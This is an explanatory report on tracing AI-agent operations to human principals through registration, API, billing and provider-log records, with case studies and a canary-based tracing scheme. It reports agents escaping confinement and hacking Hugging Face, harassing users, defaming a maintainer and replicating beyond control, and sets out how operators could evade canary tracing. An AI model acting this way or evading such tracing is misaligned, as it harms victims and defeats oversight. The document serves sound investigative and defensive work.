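# Account, infrastructure and payment trails as evidence of a human behind an AI-run operation

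## What the records are asked to show

Attribution in computer crime means linking a harmful act to whoever is responsible for it. Investigators could long assume that the evidence led to a person, and they had to identify that person. AI agents weaken that assumption because they can break into a system, run a fraud or move money through steps that no human chose one by one. Investigators now also have to ask whether anyone was behind the act, and in what sense.

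*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as a large language model running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The software that keeps this loop going, called the harness, translates the model's output into actions and the results back into input. It may include checkpoints at which a human has to approve the next step. Nobody on the victim's side can see whether a human is at those checkpoints. If one is, or if the operation serves the ends of someone less directly involved, that person (or organisation of people) is its human principal.

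Suppose an agent has copied a company's customer records and demanded a ransom. In practice, the investigator starts with fragments: the name of an account at a hosting firm, the IP address the traffic came from, an API key the agent left in a script, and the address of a cryptocurrency wallet. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider can tie the request to an account. A wallet is the means of spending the coins at an address, and any person or program with its secret key can use it. If no company holds the key for the user, the wallet is self-custodied and there is no customer file to request. A trail is a chain of records that someone can follow from the act towards a person.

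No single party holds the whole trail. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe the split for agents that run on a model vendor's servers. The victim sees the intrusion, the source accounts and the network traffic, but cannot tell which vendor's model produced them. The vendor can log the input, output, time, session and account of every call, but cannot see what the agent did with the answers. Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers leave the same kind of gap, and think ordinary investigative methods can close it in any one case. They worry about volume, because each case requires slow requests to several companies. Their analysis excludes agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own machines, since those leave no vendor log.

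### Four explanations

Fragments like the ones above fit at least four explanations.

A person may be directing the agent now, someone who reads its results, picks the next target and would notice if it stopped. In that case, the operation is ordinary crime or espionage with a new tool. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a campaign against roughly thirty targets.

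The deployer (whoever started the agent and gave it its task) may have written the instructions, perhaps for a scam, and never come back. The agent keeps writing to victims. The deployer could probably still stop it but no longer steers it.

An organisation's agent may have gone beyond a legitimate task and caused harm that was not part of it. In one of Chocron and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an agent told to reduce customer cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is another example. Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that an OpenAI agent had escaped its confinement during a security test.

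Alternatively, no person may control the operation any longer. The agent may have copied itself to machines its deployer cannot reach, or it may pay its own running costs, so nobody can stop it by cancelling a card. Reid and colleagues are concerned about failures such as agent populations replicating and capturing shared infrastructure without any principal's approval.

One operation can pass through several of these. An organisation's agent that exceeds its task may be outside anyone's control for some hours, until staff find it and shut it down. A scammer who walked away may return when money appears in the wallet. The question of who controlled an operation therefore needs a date, and it more often has an answer when it asks about a specific time, such as the night of a theft.

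### Ownership, control and intent

Investigators, journalists and courts easily confuse three findings: who owns an account, who controls the agent today, and who wanted the act. The four explanations differ on these three points.

| Explanation | Who owns the account | Who controls the agent today | Who wanted the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person directs the agent now | That person, or someone whose account they borrowed or stole | That person | That person |
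| A person launched it and left | The deployer, or a victim of account theft | Nobody steers; the deployer may still be able to stop it | The deployer, if the act fell within the task |
| An organisation's agent went beyond its task | The organisation | The organisation, once it notices | Possibly nobody, possibly an outsider |
| No person has control any longer | A former deployer, a victim of theft, or an invented identity | Nobody | The deployer at one time, or nobody |

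The outsider in the third row can plant an instruction on a web page that causes a browsing agent to start sending out its owner's data. The outsider is the only person who wanted this to happen, but owns none of the accounts and pays none of the bills, so the account and payment records lead to someone else.

Records are the best evidence of ownership, because companies make them to know whom to charge. But the name on the bill may belong to a sponsor (whoever pays the agent's running costs, knowingly or not) whose card somebody stole. Records are only partial evidence of control. A sign-in, a changed instruction or a cancelled key shows that someone could direct the agent at that moment, though a sign-in alone proves little more than access.

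These records are weakest as evidence of intent. A bank statement looks the same whether the account holder hoped for the theft or was appalled by it. The instructions the deployer wrote and the messages exchanged afterwards do bear on intent. The Hugging Face case shows that establishing who owned an agent does not establish malicious intent. OpenAI said the agent was its own, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

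### Who holds the records and what opens them

An agent operation can leave records at five points. A person or the agent itself registers a domain name or opens an account, and the provider may verify the customer's identity, which is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. A model provider issues an API key. The harness runs on a computer, often a rented one. Somebody pays for all this. The attacker's software may take instructions from a command-and-control (C2) server and send stolen data to it.

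The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets three levels of legal process for obtaining what service providers hold. With a subpoena, which does not need a judge's prior approval, the government can get the customer's name and address, session times, assigned network addresses, and the means and source of payment, including a card or bank account number. For other records, apart from the content of communications, it needs a court order and must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. It needs a warrant for content, although older exceptions in the statute still let it get some content without one. Large technology companies generally insist on a warrant even then.

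Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that an AI agent's prompts and the model's responses are both content, since courts have treated search queries and web forms that way. Federal investigators seem to agree. A Homeland Security agent sought a warrant for OpenAI's records under this statute, and the FBI served one on xAI for a suspect's prompts to its Grok model. Pfefferkorn acknowledges, however, that the Homeland Security agent may have copied the wording from an email case.

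States traditionally obtain evidence from abroad through mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to collect the evidence under its own law. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026), in *The EU’s E-Evidence Legal Framework*, describe a faster route that the European Union has added, which lets an authority in one member state send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider has 10 days to answer, or 8 hours in an emergency. A prosecutor can order subscriber and identification data, but orders for traffic data and content need a judge's approval and a sufficiently serious offence. Attacks on information systems generally qualify. The scheme has applied since 18 August 2026 and does not bind Denmark, according to CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* (2026). As of that summer, many member states had not yet passed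 the domestic laws it relies on, so an authority might not know where to address an order.

The rules on how long records must be kept come from different sources. The *Registration Data Policy* (2026) of ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, binds the companies that sell domain names. US financial institutions follow a federal regulation, the eCFR's *Nature of records and retention period* (2010). Model providers mostly set their own terms, as in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and OpenAI's developer documentation.

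| Record | Who holds it | How long they typically keep it | What opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | The registrar that sold the name, often the registry too | At least 15 months after the registrar's role ends, under the ICANN policy | A reasoned request to the registrar; a subpoena; an EU production order |
| Account and API key | Model provider | Varies; the 30-day limits below cover prompts and responses, not billing data | Subpoena; an EU production order from a prosecutor |
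| Prompts and responses | Model provider | 30 days by default at OpenAI and Anthropic, with exceptions both ways | Warrant; an EU production order with a judge's approval |
| Compute | Cloud or hosting company | No common period; stored files usually last until the customer deletes them or stops paying | Subpoena for customer and payment details; court order for other logs; warrant for the files |
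| Payment through a company | Bank, card issuer or cryptocurrency exchange | Five years in the United States, under the eCFR rule | Subpoena; mutual legal assistance abroad, since the EU's new orders exclude financial services |
| Payment on a public blockchain | Anyone with a copy of the ledger | Indefinitely | Nothing, but the ledger lists addresses and not names |
| Control link | The victim, network operators, the C2 server's host | Varies widely | The victim's consent for its own logs; subpoena for the server's customer; warrant for its contents |

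The table shows that payment and registration records, which help establish ownership, last for years and can be obtained with modest legal process. Prompts bear most directly on intent, but they require the most demanding legal process, and providers delete them within a month by default. A company that discovers an intrusion six weeks after it happened may find that the provider has already deleted the conversation that would explain it.

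The month is a default, and the actual retention period can be shorter or longer. Some business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements under which the provider keeps no prompts at all, while Anthropic holds content that its classifiers flag for up to two years. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), it has also required 30 days' retention for its most capable models since 9 June 2026, even from customers with a zero-retention agreement, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. According to OpenAI (2025), a court order in its litigation with the *New York Times* required it to keep API content indefinitely, until that obligation ended on 26 September 2025. When the agent itself runs on Anthropic's servers, the session transcripts stay until the customer deletes them, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.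 These transcripts can help an investigator, but if the customer is the suspect, the suspect can delete them.

When records may soon be deleted, a preservation request can keep them in place while lawyers prepare the legal demand for them. In the United States, a government body can make this request without going to court. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed once for another 90. The European equivalent is a formal order that a prosecutor can issue, which lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30.

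Investigators must also be able to say which account they want. OpenAI's (2025) policy on government requests, in force since 1 January 2026, requires enough information to identify the account unambiguously. An API key is probably enough, but an IP address and a wallet alone may not be. In the Homeland Security warrant, investigators instead supplied a particular prompt and its response and asked for the account behind them. Pfefferkorn infers that OpenAI can search its logs in this way, and worries that the same search could sweep in many people who typed similar things. OpenAI also tells the user before it hands anything over, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, so an investigator who wants secrecy has to obtain it first.

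OpenAI still receives few government requests for data. In the second half of 2025 it received 224 requests for non-content data and disclosed some in 146 cases, or 65%. It also received 75 requests for content and disclosed some in 62 cases, or 83%, perhaps because a judge had usually reviewed those requests already. Victims who want to sue cannot use the government's powers and need a civil subpoena or court order, which OpenAI accepts from particular California courts.

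### How much a record proves

Suppose the records show that, an hour after the agent ran out of credit, someone signed in to the paying account from a home internet connection and raised the spending limit. How strongly does that support the view that a person is directing the agent?

The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another:

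likelihood ratio = P(evidence if explanation A is true) / P(evidence if explanation B is true)

Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators would find such a sign-in in 60 of every 100 cases in which a person directs the agent, and in 3 of every 100 in which nobody does. The ratio is 60/3, or 20, and investigators multiply their earlier odds by it. An investigator who started with odds of 1 to 4 that a person was directing the agent would move to 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83%.

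Now suppose the investigator looks for a sign-in and finds none. That happens in 40 of the 100 directed cases and 97 of the 100 others, a ratio of about 0.41, so the odds that a person directed the operation fall by a factor of about 2.4. Finding a sign-in would have raised them twentyfold. In general, a missing trace of this sort is weaker evidence than a found one, because people who direct agents often leave no trace that anyone recovers, while such a trace seldom appears without a person.

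Missing logs make the failure to find a sign-in even weaker evidence. If nine-tenths of the relevant logs are gone before anyone asks for them, the sign-in turns up in 6 of 100 directed cases and 0.3 of 100 others. Finding it still gives a likelihood ratio of 20, but not finding it gives 94/99.7, or about 0.94, which is almost no evidence against human direction.

The strength of a positive find depends on the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the same record if the person was not involved. An account name alone is weak evidence if thieves commonly work through other people's accounts, because the name would then appear whether or not its owner had anything to do with the agent. Each ratio also applies to only one question. A card payment in someone's name might favour their ownership of the account by 50 to 1 but provide almost no evidence about whether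 they wanted the theft.

The absence of sign-ins can be strong evidence that nobody directed an operation if a search would almost certainly have found them had someone done so. If sign-ins turned up in 98 of 100 directed cases, finding none would give a ratio of 2/97, about 0.02, which is strong evidence against a directing person. Before drawing that conclusion, an investigator has to establish that the logs are complete for the whole period and cover every provider the operation used.

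## Registration records and identity checks

An agent that sends email, publishes code or rents a server needs accounts, and someone or something had to open them. The sign-up record is therefore often the earliest one in a trail. The customer types part of it, such as a name. The provider's systems capture another part without asking, such as the IP address the form came from. A third party may vouch for the rest, as a card issuer does when it approves a payment. Companies differ in what they ask for, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

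| What someone opens | What they type | What the provider captures | What gets checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Name, postal address, email, phone | Time of the order, IP address | Email or phone, by a link or code; the card, by its issuer |
| Email address | Name, often a birth date and a recovery address | IP address, device and time of sign-up and later sign-ins | Often a phone number, by code; at some providers nothing |
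| Phone number | Name and address | SIM and handset identifiers, cell sites used | An identity document, in countries that require one |
| Code-hosting account | Username, email | IP address, time of each upload and comment | Email, by a link |
| Social account | Display name, handle, birth date, email or phone | IP address, device, time of each sign-in and post | Email or phone, by a link or code |
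| Cloud account | Name, company, billing address, email, phone | IP address and time of each sign-in and administrative action | Phone, by code; the card, by its issuer; sometimes an identity document |

### How hard each field is to falsify

Details that users supply themselves are the weakest evidence in registration records, because anyone can give a false name, photograph or street address. ICANN's contracts require registrars to check that a postal address has the right format and that either the email address or the phone number works, but not that the customer lives at the address. Some user-supplied details also look as if a machine recorded them. In Git, the version-control software behind GitHub, the contributor's computer supplies the author name, email address and time on each code change, and the contributor can set all three to anything. GitHub separately records when the change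 arrived, which is a more reliable time.

A confirmed email address shows that whoever opened the account could read that mailbox at the time. But an agent can open a free mailbox and click the confirmation link, so the address is mainly useful for identifying which provider an investigator can ask next.

A customer can't type in a false IP address but can send traffic through a VPN, a rented server or a hacked router, so that the provider records that machine's address instead. If the agent filled in the form, the address may be that of the server its harness runs on, which leads to a hosting company rather than someone's home. Device details such as browser version and screen size come from software the customer controls and can alter. People seldom alter them consistently, so these details are more useful for linking accounts than for identifying their owners.

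A phone number usually costs money, and many countries, though not the United States or the United Kingdom, make shops check an identity document before selling a prepaid SIM card. Some services rent out a number just long enough to receive one code. Payment cards are stronger evidence of identity because the issuing bank has checked the cardholder, so a fraudster generally has to steal or borrow one. An identity document combined with a live check of the holder's face is the hardest to falsify. Image generators have made forged documents and faces cheaper to produce, but a criminal may not need a forgery if they can pay a real person to take the check.

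Timestamps fall outside this ranking because the provider's own clock records them, and the customer can only choose when to act. A timestamp does not identify anyone, but it can be good evidence of whether a human was typing.

Investigators can sometimes identify a person from fields that are easy to falsify, since people who invent a name often reuse an old nickname or a familiar mailbox. But an AI agent may have invented the name. A human was most likely involved in the steps that cost money or require a human body, such as buying the SIM card or sitting for the face check.

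### Domain owners after European privacy law

Until May 2018, anyone could look up the name, postal address, email and phone number of many domain owners in a public directory called WHOIS. Other owners paid a privacy service to list its details instead of theirs. That month the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and ICANN let registrars withhold personal details from the public. Many registrars withheld them for customers everywhere, partly because they could not easily tell whom the regulation protected. A lookup now typically gives the registrar, the registration and expiry dates, the name servers, and the owner's country and state or province, with a web form or forwarding address in place of the owner's email.

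The registrar still has the rest of the registration data. Under ICANN's current policy, an investigator can request it by stating who they are, which data they want and their legal basis for asking. The registrar must acknowledge a proper request within two business days and normally answer it within 30 days. It weighs the request against the owner's privacy and may refuse. In November 2023, ICANN also opened a central service that forwards requests to participating registrars but cannot make them disclose anything. The EU's stricter NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires member states to mandate verified registration data and an answer to legitimate requests within 72 hours, although states have been slow to write it into national law. Country-code domains such as .de have their own rules.

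An investigator with a subpoena or an EU production order can avoid this negotiation, but the record may name only a privacy service, which the investigator must then ask separately. Some companies also kept copies of the old public directory. These copies don't cover a domain someone registered last month for an agent, but they can help identify its owner if that person used the same email address to register a hobby site in 2015.

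### Joining accounts into a cluster

Investigators link accounts that share an email address or phone number, and infer that one person or group probably controls each cluster of linked accounts. For example, an agent's cloud account might share a recovery address with an old forum account that contains a real name, a home town and ten years of posts. The oldest account in a cluster is often the most useful, because its owner opened it before they had a reason to hide their identity.

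How strongly a shared registration detail links two accounts depends on how many unrelated accounts also have it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a suspect runs ten other accounts among a provider's one million, and that three of them use the suspect's phone number. If the number came from a rental service and one in 10,000 unrelated accounts has also used it, a search returns the suspect's three accounts and about 100 belonging to strangers. Each match has only about a 3% chance of being the suspect's, even though the likelihood ratio is 3,000. If the number is private and only one in ten million unrelated accounts shares it, the search returns the same three accounts and an average of 0.1 belonging to strangers, so each match has about a 97% chance of being the suspect's.

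Errors also build up along a chain. If account A shares an email address with B, B shares a phone number with C, and C shares a device with D, and each link is 90% likely to be right independently of the others, then the chain from A to D is about 73% likely to be right. Dates matter too, because phone companies give disconnected numbers to new customers, in the United States after as little as 45 days, so two accounts with the same number a year apart may belong to strangers. An email address that the provider never confirmed is very weak evidence of a link, because anyone can type somebody else's.

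One AI agent can open twenty accounts from a single mailbox. Grouping those accounts by their shared mailbox correctly links them to one operation, but investigators can trace them to a person only if at least one account is tied to someone's ordinary life.

### When the named person is a victim

A registration record can be accurate in every field and still name the wrong person. Thieves open accounts with stolen documents or take over existing accounts. Other people sell their old accounts, or are paid to pass an identity check and hand over the password. A theft victim knows nothing about the agent, but someone who sold or rented out an account has probably dealt with a person who does, and so may be a useful witness.

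Comparing what the user typed at registration with what the service recorded automatically can help distinguish stolen identities, hijacked or sold accounts, and rented accounts. A thief who opens an account with a stolen identity supplies the victim's name and birth date, but usually not the victim's phone, device or home connection. In a hijacked or sold account, those details fit the owner for years and then change, often on the day of a password reset. A rented account is harder to recognise because the owner passed the identity check, and the details may change only minutes later. None of these patterns is conclusive, since people also buy new phones and move abroad.

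Investigators should ask what else ties the named person to the account before treating them as a suspect. A fraud report from before the incident suggests that someone stole their identity. Regular sign-ins from their home connection suggest that they used the account themselves, although malware on their computer could also produce those sign-ins.

### Moltbook: counting the owners

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, launched in January 2026. Its public figures suggested a huge number of agents. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, could compare those figures with the site's records because anyone who found a key in the web page's code could access the database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1.6 million agents by Thursday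 of the following week, and the same 17,000 owners.

The figure of 17,000 is a count of owner records. Wiz queried these records for an email address and the handle and display name of an account on the social network X. A person with several X accounts could appear several times. Probably only about a third of the records included an email address. Wiz reported 35,000 exposed addresses, but 29,631 of these came from a separate sign-up list for a new product. The Reuters story *‘Moltbook’ social media site for AI agents had big security hole* put the number of owners with exposed email addresses at more than 6,000, which roughly accounts for the difference.

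The average of 88 is also a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a few people running a simple loop could account for most of them. It also did not check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request.

The database should have let an investigator trace a post to an agent and the agent to an owner, but the exposure made the first link less reliable. Each agent's record included the secret token that proved its identity to the site, so anyone who had copied the tokens could post as any agent. Wiz also found that outsiders could rewrite existing posts, and they still could for over an hour after the first repair. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the result as ambiguous identities and impersonation on a large scale. A post from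 before the repairs is weak evidence against the owner on record unless the site's logs also show where it came from.

### MJ Rathbun: an account without a known owner

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. The account then linked to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. Willison (2026) pointed to the crustacean emoji on the account's profile as a sign of OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents. The agent went by the name MJ Rathbun. A reader of Shambaugh's blog traced the profile photograph to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943, so the name and picture did not identify the person behind the account.

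The public timestamps were more useful. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh collected the account's GitHub activity using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence against a human typing every message, since a person would have needed to sleep, but much weaker evidence against a human having sent the agent an instruction at hour seven, because the activity would have looked the same. Shambaugh accepted at that point that the operator might have directed the attack.

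He also tried to draw conclusions from when the account was most active. But much of its activity was replies to other people's comments, so he thought the timing reflected when American users were awake.

Since nobody had claimed the agent, Shambaugh asked its operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This is a sensible test, but it shows only that the person controlled the account at the time of posting, and it doesn't establish their legal name.

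The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward*, the operator explains that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that the operator switched between models from several providers so that no company saw everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

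GitHub's public records cannot confirm or refute that denial, because the operator did not send messages to the agent through GitHub. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that no agent was involved and a human was pretending to be one. He bases these odds partly on the timestamps and partly on the writing style and the agent's personality file, which the operator shared and could have made up. He asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. GitHub presumably also had a confirmed email address and sign-in IP addresses, which a court could have ordered it to disclose.

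### Would cloud companies have to know their customers?

Several governments and scholars want accounts to have a verified name, which the MJ Rathbun account lacked. The oldest US plan dates from January 2021, when the White House ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. The providers would keep each customer's name, address, national identification number and contact details, the means and source of payment (including card numbers and cryptocurrency wallet identifiers), and the IP address and time of each access.

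The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal three years later. The law firm Blank Rome divides it into three parts: a written identification programme like the ones banks use, a power to restrict access for certain foreign persons or jurisdictions, and a duty to report foreigners who train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The identification programme matters most for attribution.

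None of this appears to have become law. A database entry still listed the U.S. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as a proposal in March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed by late 2026. President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order that was the basis for the training reports, but not the 2021 order on identity checks. An investigator can therefore expect to find only what a cloud company chose to collect for its own purposes. Even under the full rule, a foreign attacker using an American's stolen identity would have looked like a domestic customer.

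Since 19 November 2026, a separate, newer US rule on cloud computing has required exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau and certain other places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that US officials had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export. The new rule gives data centres a reason to find out who owns their largest customers, but someone who rents one small server for an agent's harness is far below the threshold.

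### Giving the agent an owner on record

Other proposals would identify the agent itself. Software for this already exists, but an agent can prove its identity to a server without proving who is responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish only that an agent exists and had technical permission to act. It proposes registering each AI system in an independent registry, linking it to one or more identified people or organisations, and making its authority revocable. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other safeguards depend on.

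*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which tells one AI agent from another so that the law can reward or punish the right one. It compares thin identity to know-your-customer rules in finance. Thick identity is harder to establish for AIs than for humans, because agents copy themselves, split up and disappear. In the paper's opening story, an AI authorises an illegal network connection, and afterwards nobody claims it. The AI identifies itself as a particular build of Claude, but that name is self-reported, like any other detail typed into a form.

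Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. The human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. Every official act of the A-corp would carry the certificate, so it could be traced to the owner. They expect thick identity to emerge because the A-corp would own the money and computing power its AIs need, which would give the managers good reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals.

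An A-corp's certificate would work well for tracing a loan or a purchase, but an agent does not need to sign anything to commit a break-in. Arbel and colleagues do not count an act without the certificate as an act of the A-corp. The intrusion would still have run on a computer, and if the A-corp had rented that computer with its certificate, an investigator could trace the A-corp through the hosting company. A thief could also steal a certificate, much as thieves now steal API keys, or pay someone to be listed as the owner.

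In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose that agents be "addressable", meaning that others can identify them, communicate with them and impose consequences on them. An agent could be registered with an authority or given a cryptographic address. The cryptographic address would show that the same key holder had acted twice, but would not by itself reveal who the holder was. They model this on the treatment of ships, which a court can seize when it cannot reach the owner.

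The US bills of 2026 are more modest. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026) reported in July that the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would make AI web crawlers disclose their identity and purpose. Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026) reported that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for companies after the Hugging Face intrusion. Their Stop Rogue AI Act would set national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Such standards should help an organisation find its own agents, but would do less to help a victim identify someone else's.

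### Refusing the unregistered

The obvious objection is that the people with the most to hide will not register. The operator in Shambaugh's case would not give a name even after coming forward, and a ransomware gang has stronger reasons to stay anonymous. Arbel and colleagues also think voluntary adoption will not be enough, and they turn to legal mandates.

The usual answer to the problem of unregistered agents is to make registration a condition of doing business. Banks, cloud companies and marketplaces could refuse any agent without a registered owner, and Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. An unregistered agent could still exist, but it would have trouble renting a server or getting paid. Refusal by hosting companies would probably restrict it most, because an AI cannot run without computing power.

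This reply is persuasive for agents that need something from a company that checks identities. It is less persuasive for crime, because an agent that sends fraudulent emails or breaks into a server does not need its victims to accept it as a customer. Shambaugh, who wants rules on ownership traceability, points out that people already run open models on their own computers, outside the big AI companies' control. Hosting companies in countries without the rule could also keep selling to anyone.

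Unregistered agents are also hard to recognise. As Moltbook showed, a website may be unable to tell an agent from a person, and an agent that is refused service can sign up as a human. To prevent this, companies would have to verify their human customers too, and everyone would lose some privacy.

A mandatory register would make it quick to find the ordinary company behind a malfunctioning agent, but it would be less reliable for identifying criminals. Having to register would give them more reason to steal, buy or rent an identity, so a name attached to a criminal agent would be more likely than most to belong to a victim or a paid stand-in.

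## API keys, provider logs and cloud bills

Each time an agent has to decide on a step, its harness sends a request to a model. Unless that model runs on the operator's own machines, a company receives the request, answers it and charges for it. An agent that works for a week can leave tens of thousands of dated entries against one account. Investigators can learn much more about an operation from these entries than from a sign-up form, but the account may still belong to someone who knows nothing about the operation.

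### One request, from key to invoice

Suppose an agent has broken into a company's server and listed the files there. The harness combines that list with the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, attaches an API key and sends everything to the model provider. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen keys, describes this process on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Customers with an account can view and manage their keys in a web portal. Each key is a random string of 52 letters and digits, sent in a request header. Azure's key check does not establish who sent the request.

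The provider's systems then handle the request in stages, and each stage usually leaves a record:

| Stage | What the provider records | What it can show about a person |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Time, IP address, often the name of the client software | Where the harness runs, which is often a rented server |
| The system looks up the key | The key and the account it belongs to | Whose account it is, and who was signed in when someone created the key |
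| The model reads the prompt and answers | The text in both directions, for as long as the provider keeps it | What the agent's task was, and anything a human typed |
| The meter counts usage | Tokens per request, by model and time | When the agent worked and how hard |
| The billing system charges the account | Invoice, card or credit balance | Who pays, or whose card someone is using |

Tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. Providers generally charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes.

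Most of these records describe a machine. The record of when the key was created is more useful for finding a person, because someone usually had to sign in to the portal to make or copy the key. They may have done so from home, weeks before the operation, when they had no particular reason to be careful.

Prompts are the most informative record. Most harnesses resend the conversation with every call, so a single logged request may contain everything from the first instruction onwards. An instruction shows what the deployer wanted. A correction ("no, the other server") suggests that someone was reading the results, and an approval suggests that the agent had stopped to wait for one. Prompts can also reveal who someone is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group and identifies two of its operators as undergraduates at a university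 in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. These details may well have come from prompts, since people ask chatbots for help with job applications.

The provider receives only text, so it can't see whether "approved, continue" came from a person, a second program or another model acting as a supervisor. Timing can help distinguish them. Approvals that arrive two seconds after every question, day and night, probably come from software, whereas a person's replies are slower and less regular, with breaks between them. What users say about themselves in prompts is also unreliable, since those who want a model to help with a break-in have an obvious reason to lie.

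An investigator may be the first person to read the prompts and answers a provider has stored. Microsoft says employees looking for abuse on its Azure OpenAI Service can open these records only after an automated system has flagged them.

### Matching the victim's half to the provider's

In the example above, the victim and the model provider each have a record of the same file list from 03:12. They could identify the account within minutes if they compared these records, but neither knows to contact the other.

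Chocron and colleagues propose to connect the two halves with a canary, a distinctive signal that someone plants where the agent will read it. It works like this:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority puts the canary into something the agent will read, and notes when the agent reads it. If the agent answers messages, the authority can simply write to it. Otherwise it has to guess where the agent will go next and leave the canary there, with a hook that fires when something opens the file or page.
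3. The authority sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
4. Each provider searches its own logs for that window and finds the matching sessions and accounts. It can warn or suspend the account holder itself, or give the authority a ranked list to pursue.

A wrong guess about the agent's route means that the agent never reads the canary, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

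The simplest canary, which the paper calls a lexical canary, is an exact string, such as an invented returns code in a customer-service message. It suits cases where a legitimate company's agent has gone beyond its task, because nobody at the company is trying to hide. In the experiments, the search recovered every such code that the model received. The main difficulty was getting the code to the model, since many agents strip or summarise a web page before the model reads it. When a language model did the summarising, each of the eight best-placed visible codes still got through more than 60% of the time. In hacking tests with software that removed tracking codes, 90% of the codes in filenames got through, compared with 24% of those in hidden page metadata.

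#### An operator who is trying to hide

A criminal can defeat an exact-string canary by having a program paraphrase everything the agent reads before it reaches the model. Semantic canaries are properties of the content that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Any one property is too common to identify an operation, so the authority draws a secret set of k properties from a longer list of n, and the provider reports any session in which its classifiers find at least m of the k.

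In the threat model, the operator knows the whole list and the values of k and m, and lacks only the secret draw. They can delete, translate or discard anything before it reaches the provider, but cannot see or alter the provider's logs. The properties are chosen to be ordinary, about equally common, and useful to the agent, so that removing them should also damage its work.

Suppose the operator picks s properties and removes them from everything the agent reads. They escape if those include at least k − m + 1 of the secret ones. With the 30 properties in the paper's conversation tests, five planted and three needed for a match, this means removing at least three of the five:

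P(escape) = [C(s,3)·C(30−s,2) + C(s,4)·C(30−s,1) + C(s,5)] / C(30,5)

Here C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Removing 10 of the 30 properties gives the operator a 19% chance of escape, and removing 15 gives 50%. They would have to remove 28 to be certain of escaping. These figures assume that the removal always works and that the classifiers make no mistakes.

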